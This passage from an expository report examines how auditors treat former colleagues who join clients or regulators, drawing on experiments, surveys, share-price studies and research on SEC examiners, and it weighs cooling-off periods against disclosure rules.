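The cutoffs in the American rule allow a better test. Auditors who stop work just before and just after a filing date face very different waits, as do those just under and just over the ten-hour threshold. They should otherwise be similar, so if the wait matters, the later audits of their new employers should differ. Researchers would need the audit firms' time records and enough auditors close to each cutoff. Without such data, the closest substitute is an experiment that gives auditors identical accounts and varies only whether the finance chief is a former colleague.

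## Experiments on how auditors treat former colleagues

In an experiment, researchers can give every auditor the same accounts and evidence, and change only the finance chief's work history. They assign the versions at random, so the groups should differ only by chance in skill, caution and workload. This removes the selection problem in company records, where companies choose which auditors to hire and auditors may choose safe clients to join. The drawback is that the client is imaginary.

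### The goodwill case

In March 2018, Michael Favere-Marchesi and Craig Emby of Simon Fraser University in Canada published an experiment on how auditors treat former colleagues. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are CFOs and Auditors Too Cozy?* (2018) describes it in detail. The participants were 140 managers from the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in Canada and the United States, who averaged about seven years of auditing experience. Working online, each played the continuing manager on the audit of a medium-sized biotechnology company.

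The main issue in the case was goodwill. A company that pays $100 million for a business with identifiable net assets worth $60 million records the other $40 million as goodwill. If the business later performs worse than expected, the company has to write the goodwill down, which reduces its profit. The size of any write-down depends heavily on judgement.

In the experiment, the finance chief wanted to leave goodwill at the previous year's figure. Favere-Marchesi and Emby made the evidence mixed, so a write-down was plausible but not clearly necessary. The three groups of managers differed only in what they read about the finance chief.

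| The finance chief's past | Managers | Agreed that no write-down was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Partner at the manager's own firm until two years ago, who had worked with the manager on this client and others | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Former partner at another Big Four firm | 48 | 23 (48%) |
| No information | 46 | 18 (39%) |

Combined, 44% of the second and third groups agreed with the finance chief, but the second group alone is the better comparison for the first, because both read about a former Big Four partner. The gap between the first and second groups is 28 percentage points, though with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 47 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the effect exists, but it gives only a rough idea of its size. The 9-point difference between the second and third groups could easily be due to chance.

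Because the evidence was mixed, nobody can say the managers who agreed were wrong. But all the managers saw the same facts about goodwill, so the finance chief's past must have changed some of their conclusions.

It is less clear which part of that past mattered. The former colleague had worked at the same firm, knew the manager personally, had probably been the manager's superior, and had helped audit this company. An outsider from another firm had none of these advantages. The combination is realistic, since cooling-off rules are meant to cover people like this, but a former partner the manager had never met might have had much less influence.

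### Lowered skepticism or reasonable trust

Favere-Marchesi and Emby also asked the managers how confident they were in their decisions. Among those who agreed with the finance chief, the first two groups were about equally confident, and both were significantly more confident than the managers who knew nothing about the finance chief's career.

The researchers saw two possible explanations for why the managers readily agreed with a former partner of their own firm. The managers may have been less skeptical, but the confidence results suggest that they also found a former Big Four partner credible. A former partner probably does understand how to value goodwill, and an auditor can reasonably give that expertise some weight.

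Credibility explains the confidence results better than it explains the gap in agreement. Both former partners had similar credentials, yet far more managers agreed with the one from their own firm. They might have sincerely believed that their firm's partners were more competent than its rivals', or that this partner's knowledge of the client made the figure more reliable. If they had agreed out of loyalty while privately doubting the figure, they should have been less confident than the managers who agreed with the other partner, but they were not. This comparison is loose, though, because it leaves out the managers who disagreed, about half of those dealing with the other partner but only a quarter of those dealing with their own firm's.

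If the managers really were persuaded, the problem is harder to deal with than deliberate favouritism, because they would have had nothing to hide or report. Their trust may also have been misplaced. A finance chief's expertise is a reason to think he or she can value goodwill properly, but not a reason to think this has happened when the company would prefer a higher figure.

A laboratory game offers some evidence on whether former auditors deserve their old colleagues' trust. Players acting as reporters chose how aggressively to report, and players acting as auditors chose how diligently to check. Some of the reporters had played as auditors first. Large penalties for aggressive reporting had more effect on them than on those who had only been reporters, particularly on those who had checked diligently as auditors.

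Having been an auditor may make someone a more careful reporter, at least when the penalties are large. But the differences in reporting appeared mainly in the first eight rounds of a stage and had mostly disappeared by the last eight. Similarly, company records show that finance chiefs with audit experience report more aggressively the longer they have been away from auditing. The game modelled auditors who join other firms' clients, so it did not include any tie between the reporter and the auditor.

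### Belonging to the same firm

The usual explanation for the alumni effect comes from social identity theory in psychology. It holds that people base part of their identity on the groups they belong to, and tend to favour and trust fellow members. An auditor may therefore still see a former colleague as one of the group, even though the client now pays that person's salary.

In *The Impact of Management Alumni Affiliation and Persuasion Tactics*, Bhattacharjee and Brown (2018) tested this explanation with a case about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. They compared a client manager who had worked at the auditor's firm with an equally experienced one who had not, so differences in professional experience cannot explain the results. Auditors identified more with the alumnus, which gave the alumnus more influence over their judgement.

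The result reversed when the manager used a common persuasion tactic. The tactic worked for the outsider, but when the alumnus used it, the auditors became more skeptical and were less persuaded. They seemed better able to recognize the tactic as inappropriate when it came from an alumnus. Brown said in a public radio interview, *Alumni Affiliation* (Jackson, 2022), that auditors with such a bond "kind of rise to the occasion".

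The experiment is only partly encouraging, because an alumnus who doesn't push still has more influence than an outsider. Former auditors should also know better than most people how to avoid seeming pushy. The ones Daoust and Malsch interviewed steered their audits mostly with tidy files and helpful advice, which few auditors would regard as pressure.

A waiting period is a weaker remedy if the effect comes from shared identity than if it comes from friendship. Auditors who never worked with a former partner of their firm may still trust that person solely because of the shared firm.

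Auditors can also come to identify with the client itself. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept its preferred position. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more strongly with their profession, were less likely to accept it. The survey cannot establish causation, since auditors may come to identify with a client because they often agree with it. It gives some support to the common safeguard of assigning more experienced people to the audit when a colleague has joined the client. Experience is not complete protection, however, because the managers in the goodwill case had been auditing for about seven years.

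### An experiment that found no effect

Unlike some other experiments, *Impact of the CFO's affiliation on auditor independence* (Martinov‐Bennie, Cohen and Simnett, 2011) found no sign that auditors were less independent when a client's finance chief was an alumnus of their firm or a former auditor. In the experiment, 52 audit partners and managers in Australia considered a case in which the client wanted an aggressive accounting treatment. The finance chief was described as a former partner of either the auditor's own firm or another firm, who had worked either in auditing or in other services such as tax. On average, the auditors showed little support for the treatment and asked for a significantly larger correction than the client had proposed.

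The experiment was small, which is one reason for caution. If the 52 participants were split evenly, only 26 dealt with an alumnus. With groups of that size, a simple yes-or-no test would miss a gap as large as the one in the goodwill case about four times in ten.

Differences between the cases could also reconcile the results. Auditors may resist a former colleague who proposes something plainly aggressive, but give the same person the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is balanced. That would fit Bhattacharjee and Brown's finding that auditors react badly when an alumnus visibly oversteps. If this is right, the alumni effect would mostly influence estimates such as goodwill and bad debts, where it is hard to prove afterwards that the auditor was too lenient.

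Martinov‐Bennie and colleagues suggest another explanation, that auditors had become less willing to go along with clients after Enron and the collapse of the Australian insurer HIH. The goodwill experiment took place later and in other countries, where this caution may have faded or never been as strong. No experiment has repeated the same case in both places or at both times, so this remains a guess.

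### Junior auditors and the evidence they collect

Partners and managers make the final judgements in an audit, but junior staff collect much of the evidence. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Earley, Kuselias and MacKenzie (2024) tested how novice auditors behave when their contact at the client used to work for their firm. The novices collected more evidence from alumni than from other contacts, contrary to what most earlier research would suggest. Perhaps they felt more comfortable making requests of someone who once had to ask the same questions.

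The benefit reversed when the novices were mentally depleted. They then relied too heavily on the relationship and stopped collecting evidence too early. The experiment draws on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control is a limited resource that effort uses up. Psychologists disagree about whether self-control works this way, but even if it doesn't, a tired junior in the busy season may well accept a friendly explanation and move on.

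An audit manager can correct a junior's poor judgement if the evidence is in the file. But Earley and colleagues, like Daoust and Malsch, point out that the manager can't spot the problem from the file if the junior never collected the evidence. American rules require a second review of the audit when a former auditor joins a client soon after leaving the firm. This review has the same weakness if the reviewer works only from the file.

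Daoust and Malsch's interviews show how closely alumni and junior staff can work together. One interviewee, who had run a company's audit before joining the company, agreed with the audit partner to keep training the senior auditor who took over. Another recalled an auditor coming to ask what a test was for. Some audit teams tried to pass part of the audit work to alumni, and one interviewee complained, "We fight with them every year".

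A junior auditor who learns how to do a test from the person whose figures it covers cannot judge whether the test is good enough. Several of the alumni interviewed also challenged the auditors' methods, and two persuaded them to change their estimate of an error in the accounts. The alumni may well have been right, but a colleague without audit experience would have found it harder to win the argument. One interviewee said that such colleagues don't know they can refuse an auditor's request.

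The auditors and their former colleagues felt loyal to each other. One former auditor worried about what people at his old firm would think of his work as a client. Another had dinner with three members of the audit team only three months after working alongside them, and had to make an effort to remember which side he was on. Feelings like these might make alumni more honest with the auditors as well as more influential. The interviews had no comparison group, so they don't show whether the audits were better or worse as a result.

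Daoust and Malsch recommend that more experienced auditors deal with former auditors at the client, and that the team also get information from employees who have never been auditors. Firms could do both at little cost. Unlike a waiting period, these steps would also work for alumni who left many years ago or whose jobs are too junior for the cooling-off rules to cover.

### What the alumni expect

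Alumni may be the first to know whether they have special influence over their former firm. In *Auditors' Employment With Clients And Interaction With Their Former CPA Firm*, Iyer and Raghunandan (2002) asked alumni working for clients whether they could resolve a disagreement with their auditor more easily if the auditor was their former firm. More said no than yes. Men were more likely than women to expect an advantage, and former audit staff were more likely to expect one than alumni from other parts of the firm.

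Iyer and Rama (2004), in *Clients' Expectations on Audit Judgments*, surveyed 124 accountants who had become chief executives, chief financial officers, controllers or treasurers. Those with audit experience were no more likely than the others to think they could persuade the auditor in a dispute. Executives were more confident of this if they thought their company was important to the audit partner, and somewhat more confident if the auditor was fairly new to the company. Commercial pressure therefore seemed to affect their confidence more than a past career in auditing did. This finding concerns audit experience in general, so it is only indirect evidence about executives who had worked for the firm that now audited their company.

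These surveys suggest that alumni do not routinely expect favours, but they are weaker evidence about whether alumni receive them. People may not like to admit to such influence, or may not notice it. The finance chief in the goodwill case did not have to ask for special treatment, and could not have known that an outsider would have met more resistance.

### How far the results apply to real audits

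Iacone (2018), in *Auditor's Move to Client Company Can Erode Independence*, reports that Cindy Fornelli, head of the Center for Audit Quality, an AICPA affiliate, questioned the goodwill experiment's method and said that nobody could measure whether such relationships influence an auditor's judgement. This goes too far, because random assignment makes it possible to measure that influence in a hypothetical case. A fairer question is whether the result would be the same in a real audit.

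On a real audit, the lead partner and a reviewing partner would check the manager's view of an important goodwill figure, and the firm might consult a valuation specialist. A serious mistake could bring a lawsuit or a penalty from the regulator. These checks and risks should make real auditors more careful than people answering an online questionnaire, unless the partners trust the former colleague too.

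Other differences could make the experiments understate the effect. The managers only read that the finance chief was a former colleague, while a real auditor may face someone who trained them and whom they may one day ask for a job. The managers also had no fees to protect, and some may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to appear strict. It is hard to know which differences matter more, so the 28-point gap should not be read as an estimate of how often real auditors give way.

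### How long the effect lasts

Favere-Marchesi said that a wait of one or two years is obviously not enough, and that five or ten years might be. Lynn Turner, the former SEC chief accountant, told Iacone that either a three-year wait or an outright ban would help. The experiment supports Favere-Marchesi's view that one or two years is too short, at least for a former partner who worked closely with the current manager. It does not support any particular longer period, because every manager who read about a former colleague read that this person had left two years earlier.

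The two years in the case also ran from the day the partner left the audit firm. Under the American and EU rules, an auditor can complete the waiting period while still at the firm and then go straight to the client. If the effect fades after people leave, it should be stronger when that happens than in the experiment.

None of these experiments appears to have varied the length of the cooling-off period. The closest evidence is Iyer and Raghunandan's survey, which found no significant relationship between whether alumni expected an advantage and either their rank at the firm or the time since they left. This result gives little reason to think a longer wait would help, but alumni's expectations are weak evidence of what auditors would decide.

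Researchers could give different managers the same goodwill case, telling each one that the finance chief left one, two, five or ten years ago. They would need about 170 managers for each date, more than took part in the entire original experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the effect had halved from 28 points to 14 between two of those dates.

Changing the date a former colleague left the firm in a written case would show how auditors think they should treat that colleague, but not how friendship and respect fade over time. Researchers might get better evidence by asking each auditor to name several real colleagues who left the firm at different times, then randomly choosing one to be the finance chief in the case.

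## What companies gain from former auditors and what a waiting period costs

Companies hire their former auditors because they expect to benefit, so they lose something by having to wait, even if the wait makes audits more reliable. Favere-Marchesi's waiting period of five or ten years would be easier to justify if that loss were small. Share prices offer one way to estimate it.

### How investors react to a hire

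When a company announces a new finance chief, its share price gives some idea of what investors think the appointment is worth. Researchers measure this with an event study. In a common version, they use past prices to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market, then calculate an abnormal return for each day around the announcement:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

R is the day's return on the company's shares, M is the return on the whole market, and a and b describe the usual relationship between the two. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5, so the shares normally move one and a half times as far as the market. If the market rises 0.4% over three days, the shares should rise 0.6%. If they actually rise 1.8%, the abnormal return is the difference, 1.2%.

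A single abnormal return is weak evidence of a hire's effect, because other news may have moved the shares. Averaged over many announcements, the effects of other news tend to cancel out. If abnormal returns typically vary by six percentage points from one hire to the next, the average for about 200 hires will typically be off by only 0.4 points.

*The hiring of accounting and finance officers from audit firms* (Geiger, Lennox and North, 2007) applied this method to hires between 1985 and July 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The main figures here come from a summary by HKUST, a Hong Kong university. Of 3,176 new finance and accounting officers, 193 (6.1%) came straight from the company's own audit firm. The average abnormal return was 1.2% for these 193 hires and 0.2% for the whole sample, which implies about 0.1% for the other hires. At smaller companies that hired from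 their auditor, the average was 2.2%.

Investors may have liked these hires because a former auditor already knows the company's systems and staff. They may also have taken the hire as a sign of the company's health, since someone who has seen the books is unlikely to join a company in trouble. Both explanations fit the larger reaction at smaller companies, which have fewer finance staff to make up for a weak finance chief and fewer analysts following them. A waiting period that blocks such a hire destroys value if investors were responding to the person's skill, but if they were responding to the signal, it mostly delays good news they would have learned anyway.

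### Why investors' approval doesn't settle the matter

A share price reflects the net effect of everything investors expect, so a rise doesn't show that later audits were sound. If a better finance chief adds 2% to a company's value and a weaker audit takes away 0.8%, the shares still rise by 1.2%.

Investors also have to guess how the hire will affect the audit, because they react before the former auditor's old colleagues have examined any accounts under the new arrangement. Any damage might not come to light for years. Even a correct guess would reflect only the interests of current shareholders. A shareholder who plans to sell next year may profit from a lenient audit at the buyer's expense, and lenders have no stake in the share price.

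Geiger, Lennox and North therefore also looked for signs of harm in the accounts. They found no significant difference in abnormal accruals. According to HKUST, the SEC later took enforcement action over misleading accounts at 0.5% of the companies that hired from their auditor and 3.1% of the others. There were only 193 such hires, so 0.5% is a single company, and the higher rate would have produced about six. Chance alone would give a result this low only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But the low rate could also reflect which companies auditors choose to join.

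The researchers concluded that the American restriction "may have been unnecessary", partly because these hires were so uncommon. This also means the restriction blocks few appointments, so companies lose little from it in total. The study compares immediate hires from the audit firm with all other hires, so it cannot show how much of the gain would have remained after a year's wait.

### Former partners on the audit committee

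Some former auditors join a client's board instead of its finance department. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required public companies to disclose whether their audit committee had a financial expert, and to explain why if it didn't. This increased demand for retired audit partners. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq make former auditors wait three years before they count as independent directors, and only independent directors can sit on the audit committee.

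Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019), in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, studied American clients of the Big Four from 2004 to 2012. The sample contained 4,906 companies, according to a press release from the American Accounting Association (2019). In an average year, about 6% of them had an audit committee member who was a former partner of the company's auditor. The researchers weighted the other companies so that the two groups matched on average in size, profitability and other measured characteristics. Weighting does not remove unmeasured differences, such as how seriously a board takes its accounts.

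Companies with such a member had 21% lower odds of restating the year's accounts, which means that about 13 in 100 sets of accounts later needed correcting instead of 16. The companies were also 26% less likely to be late in reporting a material weakness, a serious flaw in the controls that prevent or catch errors. They paid 3% less for their audits and got their audit reports about 1% sooner, a difference of less than a day.

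The study also covers former partners of other Big Four firms, so it can separate the effect of a tie to the audit firm from that of a former partner's skills. It makes the same distinction for chief executives and finance chiefs. The table shows the study's estimates as changes in the odds of a restatement, compared with companies that had no such person.

| Former partner's position | From the company's own auditor | From another Big Four firm |
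|---|---|---|
| Audit committee member | 21% lower | 5% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Chief executive or finance chief | 56% lower | 48% lower |

Christensen and colleagues attribute the benefit on audit committees to the tie, since former partners from other firms seemed to make no difference. But the estimate for those partners is imprecise. Their true effect could plausibly be anything from 32% lower odds to 33% higher, a range that includes the 21% found for members with a tie.

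The figures for executives are more surprising. Menon and Williams had found that, before 2002, companies with former partners of their auditor had larger abnormal accruals, but in the later period such companies restated their accounts much less often. Companies with executives from other audit firms restated almost as rarely, so audit training may explain most of the improvement. However, the researchers designed their matching for audit committees, and only about 2% of the sample had an executive of either kind.

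### Reasons to doubt the benefit

A company restates its accounts only if somebody finds an error. New auditors often find old mistakes, but Christensen and colleagues report that companies with an affiliated committee member were 35% less likely to dismiss their auditor the following year. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect undiscovered errors. The result on material weaknesses does little to rule this out, because the study uses later restatements to identify weaknesses that were reported late.

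The results are probably also less certain than they look. The study counts each company's accounts for each year as separate evidence, but the average company appears almost five times, and one error can run through several years' accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, the AICPA affiliate, helped pay for the research. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason why independent replication would be especially useful.

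Paul Wong, one of the researchers, made a more modest claim in UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*. He said the audits were cheaper but their quality was "no different" from that of other companies' audits. If he is right, the former partners made audits more efficient but not better.

A Chinese study by He and colleagues found worse audits where auditors and audit committee members had social ties, including shared schooling and teacher-student relationships. Christensen and colleagues point out that the Big Four audited only 6% of that sample, and that the harm did not appear among Big Four clients. Large firms' internal checks may make such ties safer, or a shared employer may matter less than a friendship.

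In *Audit Committee Expertise*, a University of Washington dissertation, Szerwo (2017) found that former audit partners on audit committees did not outperform other financial experts, such as people who had supervised a finance department but never prepared or audited accounts. The dissertation covers 24,163 annual observations of American companies from 2006 to 2014 and measures the quality of their accounts by restatements, accruals and material weaknesses.

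Only former partners who had first joined an audit committee before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were consistently associated with better accounts. Szerwo tested whether this was because well-run companies attract former partners, and found no link between the quality of a company's accounts and whether it appointed one the following year. Naiker and Sharma had earlier found fewer material weaknesses at companies with former partners on the committee. When Szerwo re-ran the relevant part of their study for 2004, only former partners with audit committee appointments before the Act were associated with fewer weaknesses.

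The share of audit committees with a former partner grew from 12.9% in 2002 to 28.0% in 2014. The earlier group of former partners may have done better because boards at first chose them for their ability and later chose them to satisfy the expertise requirement. Or the earlier group may have done better because they had more experience as directors and boards had already replaced the weak ones. Either way, a retired partner's qualifications do not guarantee good oversight.

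The dissertation conflicts with Christensen and colleagues less than it first seems to, because the two studies compare different groups. The dissertation compares former partners as a group with other financial experts, while Christensen and colleagues compare former partners of the current auditor with everyone else. In the latter sample, former partners of other Big Four firms were about twice as common as those of the current auditor and had no measurable effect. Together, the studies suggest that if former partners improve audits, knowing how the current audit firm works may matter more than general expertise.

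### Why a director differs from a finance chief

Unlike a finance chief, an audit committee member has good reason to want the auditor to find mistakes. Auditors who defer to a former partner on the committee are deferring to someone who is supposed to support them against management. A director who knows how the audit firm works can also ask better questions about what the team tested and spot evasive answers.

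The audit committee decides whether to replace the auditor, so a former partner on the committee may protect old colleagues who are doing a poor job. This could explain the lower dismissal rate, but so could satisfaction with a good audit. Christensen and colleagues found fewer dismissals when a former partner chaired the committee, whether or not the chair came from the current auditor, so former auditors may simply dislike changing firms.

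*Do Former Audit Firm Partners on Audit Committees Procure Greater Non-Audit Services* (Naiker, Sharma and Sharma, 2013) found that companies with former audit partners on the audit committee bought less consulting and other non-audit work from their auditor, whether or not the former partner came from that firm. Purchases also fell after a former partner joined. Former partners who wanted to reward their old firm could have approved more of this work, so these results, together with the slightly lower audit fees, are fairly good evidence against financial favouritism.

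Naiker, Sharma and Sharma concluded that the three-year wait for directors may not be warranted, and Christensen and colleagues warned that a wait can delay the improvements that qualified people would make to audits. But the former partners in the Christensen study had generally served a wait under these rules before joining. Their good record might be partly a result of the rules, so it doesn't show that people who came straight from the audit would have done equally well.

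The exchanges' rules still look odd given this evidence. A former auditor can become finance chief after the audit firm completes one full annual audit but must wait three years to count as an independent director, even though the finance chief is better placed to mislead the auditors. The longer wait for directors makes sense only if the main worry is that the audit committee will be too lenient with the audit firm.

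### What companies and auditors lose by waiting

If investors judged the hires correctly, the share-price study gives a rough upper limit on what a lost hire costs shareholders. The share-price reactions to hires from the audit firm and to other hires differed by about one percentage point, or $1 million for a company worth $100 million. At smaller companies, the gap was perhaps twice as large. The true cost should be lower, because investors were probably reacting in part to the signal and because the company may find another good candidate, such as a former auditor from a different firm.

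The company could instead hire the same person after the wait, but Daugherty and Dickins note that someone who has waited is less familiar with its current practices, and that staff changes in the meantime may make it harder to adapt. A company's accounting systems and industry usually change more slowly than the audit plan, though, so a wait of about a year should remove more of the danger than of the benefit. After ten years, little of the person's useful knowledge would be left, and some of their caution might be gone too if former auditors become more aggressive with time, as Condie and colleagues found.

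A company that hires one of its auditors before the waiting period ends has to change its audit firm. Daugherty and Dickins give the example of a company that hires a member of its audit team in December 2007, during the audit of that year's accounts. The audit firm could not then give an opinion on the accounts for 2007 or 2008, and a new firm would have to start on the 2007 accounts when the year was almost over.

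Changing auditors is not always expensive. Christensen and colleagues estimate that companies in their first year with a new auditor paid about 19% less in fees than similar companies, and their accounts were not significantly more likely to need restating. But most of those companies could choose when to change and invite firms to compete for the work. A company that loses its auditor in December has much less bargaining power, and its managers must explain the business to a new team at the busiest time of the year. Most companies will prefer to give up the hire, so the rule probably does most of its harm by preventing appointments.

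The effect on auditing as a career is harder to estimate. The 193 direct hires in the share-price study amount to about 11 a year, so very few auditors moved straight into a client's top finance posts. The hope of such a job could still attract many people who never get one, and the Moody's analysts in Kempf's study were more accurate when their chances of an outside job improved. But the American rule still lets auditors take junior posts, join other companies or move later, and they can spend the wait at their own firm. A rule that made them leave the profession for a year without pay would be much more likely to put recruits off.

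### Disclosure instead of a fixed wait

Daugherty and Dickins object that the American rule is "one size fits all". It ignores an auditor's rank, treats one year on the audit the same as five, and makes no allowance for how well the company is governed. They also say that it covers a person who worked on the audit for a single day, which is a slight exaggeration because the SEC's ten-hour threshold excuses most such people.

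They propose to replace the waiting period with disclosure. A company that hired a former auditor would tell investors the person's rank, how long the person had worked at the audit firm and how many of those years were spent on the company's audit. Investors could then weigh the risks against the benefits. If they disliked the hire, the share price would fall, and companies would learn to avoid such hires without a rule.

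This depends on investors paying attention to companies' disclosures about their audits, and earlier research suggests that they do. Daugherty and Dickins cite studies in which share prices fell when companies first disclosed material weaknesses and when auditors resigned, but not when companies dismissed their auditors. But a finance chief's career is much harder for investors to price than these events, because it shows only that a problem is possible, not that one already exists.

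If a large company with an independent audit committee and a chief executive who owns less than 5% of the shares hired its audit manager as finance chief, investors might not react, even if the manager started immediately. If a small company whose chief executive owns 51% made the same hire, they might sell however long the manager had waited. The second case shows a weakness in the proposal. A chief executive with a majority of the shares can outvote everyone else and may decide that a compliant auditor is worth a lower share price, so the market's penalty would do least to deter the riskiest hires. Investors might not have imposed the penalty at all, since before 2002 they reacted most favourably to hires by smaller companies.

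Favere-Marchesi drew the opposite conclusion from the goodwill experiment. He suggested a much longer wait and told CPA Practice Advisor that it might be right to ban audits entirely at companies where a former engagement partner holds a top job. He conceded that how the profession and companies would react was "another matter".

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Daugherty and Dickins ask what investors want, whereas the experiment tested what auditors do. An investor who learns that the finance chief spent six years on the company's audit still cannot tell whether the auditors accepted a doubtful goodwill figure. Disclosure may therefore improve independence in appearance, or at least let investors judge it, but do little for independence in fact.

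Disclosure would work better alongside a waiting period than in place of one. It could cover alumni who left the audit firm too long ago for a waiting period to affect them, and it would give researchers a complete list of moves to study. A sentence or two about a new finance chief's career should also cost companies almost nothing. According to Sibayan (2025) in *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes*, the SEC was considering changes to its conflict-of-interest rules for auditors in December 2025, and its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, wanted to look more closely at what disclosures cost companies.

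### Whether outsiders value the wait

When the SEC adopted the one-year rule in 2003, it described the passage of time as an additional safeguard to reduce the "perceived loss of independence". The rule should therefore make outsiders more confident, whatever its effect on the audit. In Imhoff's 1978 survey, a waiting period reassured respondents, though bankers and analysts wanted a longer one than accountants did.

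Later surveys had similar results. *Audit firm independence safeguards for the revolving door practice*, by Warrick and Booker, describes a 1993 study by Koh and Mahathevan in which company managers in Singapore doubted an auditor's independence more after a gap of six months than after 30 months. The managers worried most when a supervisor on the audit took a financial reporting job. In 2010 Wright and Booker asked members of American state accountancy boards about an audit manager who became a client's chief accounting officer. The board members had more confidence in the audit firm's independence if the manager had waited at least a year, but the researchers had not told them what other safeguards the firm had to follow.

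Warrick and Booker gave bank loan officers a case about a private company that hired its audit manager as controller and then applied for a bank loan. Every version described the profession's existing safeguards, such as changing the audit plan and reviewing the audit internally. One version added a compulsory review by another audit firm, and another added a one-year waiting period. The loan officers rated their confidence in the auditor's independence from zero to ten. The average was 6.44 with the existing safeguards alone and 7.48 with the waiting period, a difference that was not statistically significant.

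The researchers took this as evidence that the existing safeguards work as well as stricter ones, but the experiment is too small to show that. Only 46 of the 1,125 loan officers they contacted gave usable answers, or about 15 for each version. An experiment with groups that small could easily miss a real difference of one point, and the waiting period did produce the highest average.

Daugherty and Dickins (2010), in *An examination of perceptions of auditor independence and financial reporting quality*, ran an experiment that varied the wait and the strength of the company's governance. Participants thought the auditor was about equally independent whether or not the new recruit had waited a year. They expected the best financial statements from a company with strong governance that had hired a member of its audit team without a wait. Daugherty and Dickins concluded that disclosure might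 be enough, but the finding about the best statements applies only to well-governed companies, and they were testing an alternative they had proposed themselves.

Other safeguards can also reassure outsiders. Wilson (2017), in *Client-To-Auditor Employment Offers and Auditor Independence in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, asked 96 nonprofessional investors about a client that had offered a job to a member of its audit team. The investors considered the auditors more objective when the safeguards were stronger.

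These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare a waiting period with different alternatives. People value a waiting period when the alternative appears to be no protection, but less so when they know that the audit firm has changed its audit plan and reviewed the work, or that the company has a strong audit committee. Most investors never learn what an audit firm did after an auditor left to join a client, so a fixed waiting period may reassure them more than better safeguards they cannot see.

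## The revolving door at audit and securities regulators

A company that finds its auditor too strict can hire another one, so an audit firm that gives way to a former colleague may be doing so to protect its fees. Companies cannot dismiss the SEC or the PCAOB, so studies of people who move between these regulators and industry can examine professional ties with less interference from commercial pressure. Regulators also resemble the government institutes that test AI models more closely than private auditors do.

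The PCAOB and the SEC both recruit from the firms whose work they check. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, reviewed LinkedIn profiles in November 2019 and found that a large percentage of the PCAOB's staff had worked at a Big Four firm. The SEC has few other places to recruit from, because the six largest audit firms audit more than 90% of the country's major listed companies, as a former academic fellow at the agency pointed out in NACD's *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door*.

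### From audit firms to the SEC

Examiners at the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance review the accounts of public companies and send questions when something looks wrong. The company answers, and sometimes has to restate its accounts. Many examiners used to work for the Big Four, so a former Deloitte accountant may review accounts that Deloitte audited. The examiner is judging the company, not the audit firm, but a serious error would embarrass the auditors who approved the accounts.

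Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, used freedom of information requests to trace the careers of more than 250 of these accountants, and studied over 19,000 reviews. They measured how often examiners missed errors by looking at accounts that companies later restated, which were known to contain errors. Review teams that included a former employee of the company's auditor were about 30% less likely to catch the error.

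The University of Texas, where the research began, has published two articles about it. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* gives detection rates of 32% for teams without such a tie and 16–19% for teams with one, depending on team size. Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes the same paper, so all these accounts are of one study and do not confirm each other. The detection rates imply that teams with a tie were 41–50% less likely to catch an error, which is more than the 30% in the 2024 summary. Perhaps the estimate changed before publication, or the 30% allows for other differences between the reviews. The difference is large by either figure, although even teams without a tie missed most of the errors.

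Kubic and colleagues found that examiners with a tie were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that was wrong. When they did ask about it, their questions were less likely to lead to a restatement, and they challenged the company's answers less.

In the goodwill experiment, the evidence was mixed, so the managers who trusted their former colleague may have been right. In the SEC study, the accounts were wrong and the examiners missed it, so their trust is harder to defend. As far as the researchers could tell, the SEC did not assign reviews at random, which weakens the study, but the pattern of assignments is reassuring. Examiners had a 3% chance of reviewing a former employer's client in their first year and a 25% chance in their second. If the Big Four have roughly equal shares of the companies under review, 25% is about the rate to expect if the SEC stopped considering the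 tie after a year.

Toynbee says these examiners had no financial stake in their old firm and no continuing relationship with it, and suspects that the bias is unconscious. This fits the idea that auditors favour alumni because they still identify with the same firm, except that here the alumnus is doing the checking.

The bias was strongest in the first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. It was also weaker in examiners who had worked somewhere else between the audit firm and the SEC. This is some of the best evidence that time away from a firm reduces loyalty to it, and it suggests that a one-year cooling-off period is too short. But some of the fading may have occurred because examiners who stay at the SEC for five years were never very attached to their old firm.

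Kubic thinks a period longer than one year could improve the reviews, and notes that the American Accounting Association restricts people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years. Toynbee warns that a fixed cutoff might be hard to apply because the SEC has limited staff. Still, this kind of waiting period is much less restrictive than a ban on taking a job. The agency would lose some freedom in assigning work, but it would not have to turn anyone away. Although 76% of the reviewers had a tie to a Big Four firm, an examiner from Deloitte could keep reviewing the clients of EY, KPMG and PwC.

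Reassigning work is less practical for the people in charge, whose decisions affect every firm. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired Big Four partner. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer, in *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*, predicted lighter oversight of auditors under the new board, partly because of his background and partly because other new members favour deregulation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019), a study of the SEC's senior officials, discusses pairing division directors hired from outside with a deputy from within the agency. The deputy might notice a blind spot that the director shares with former colleagues.

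### SEC lawyers who leave for private practice

As with the Moody's analysts in Kempf's study, the hope of a job in industry could make officials more lenient or more strict. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials are more lenient because employers want contacts at the agency or are repaying favours. Under the human capital hypothesis, they are stricter because employers want expertise.

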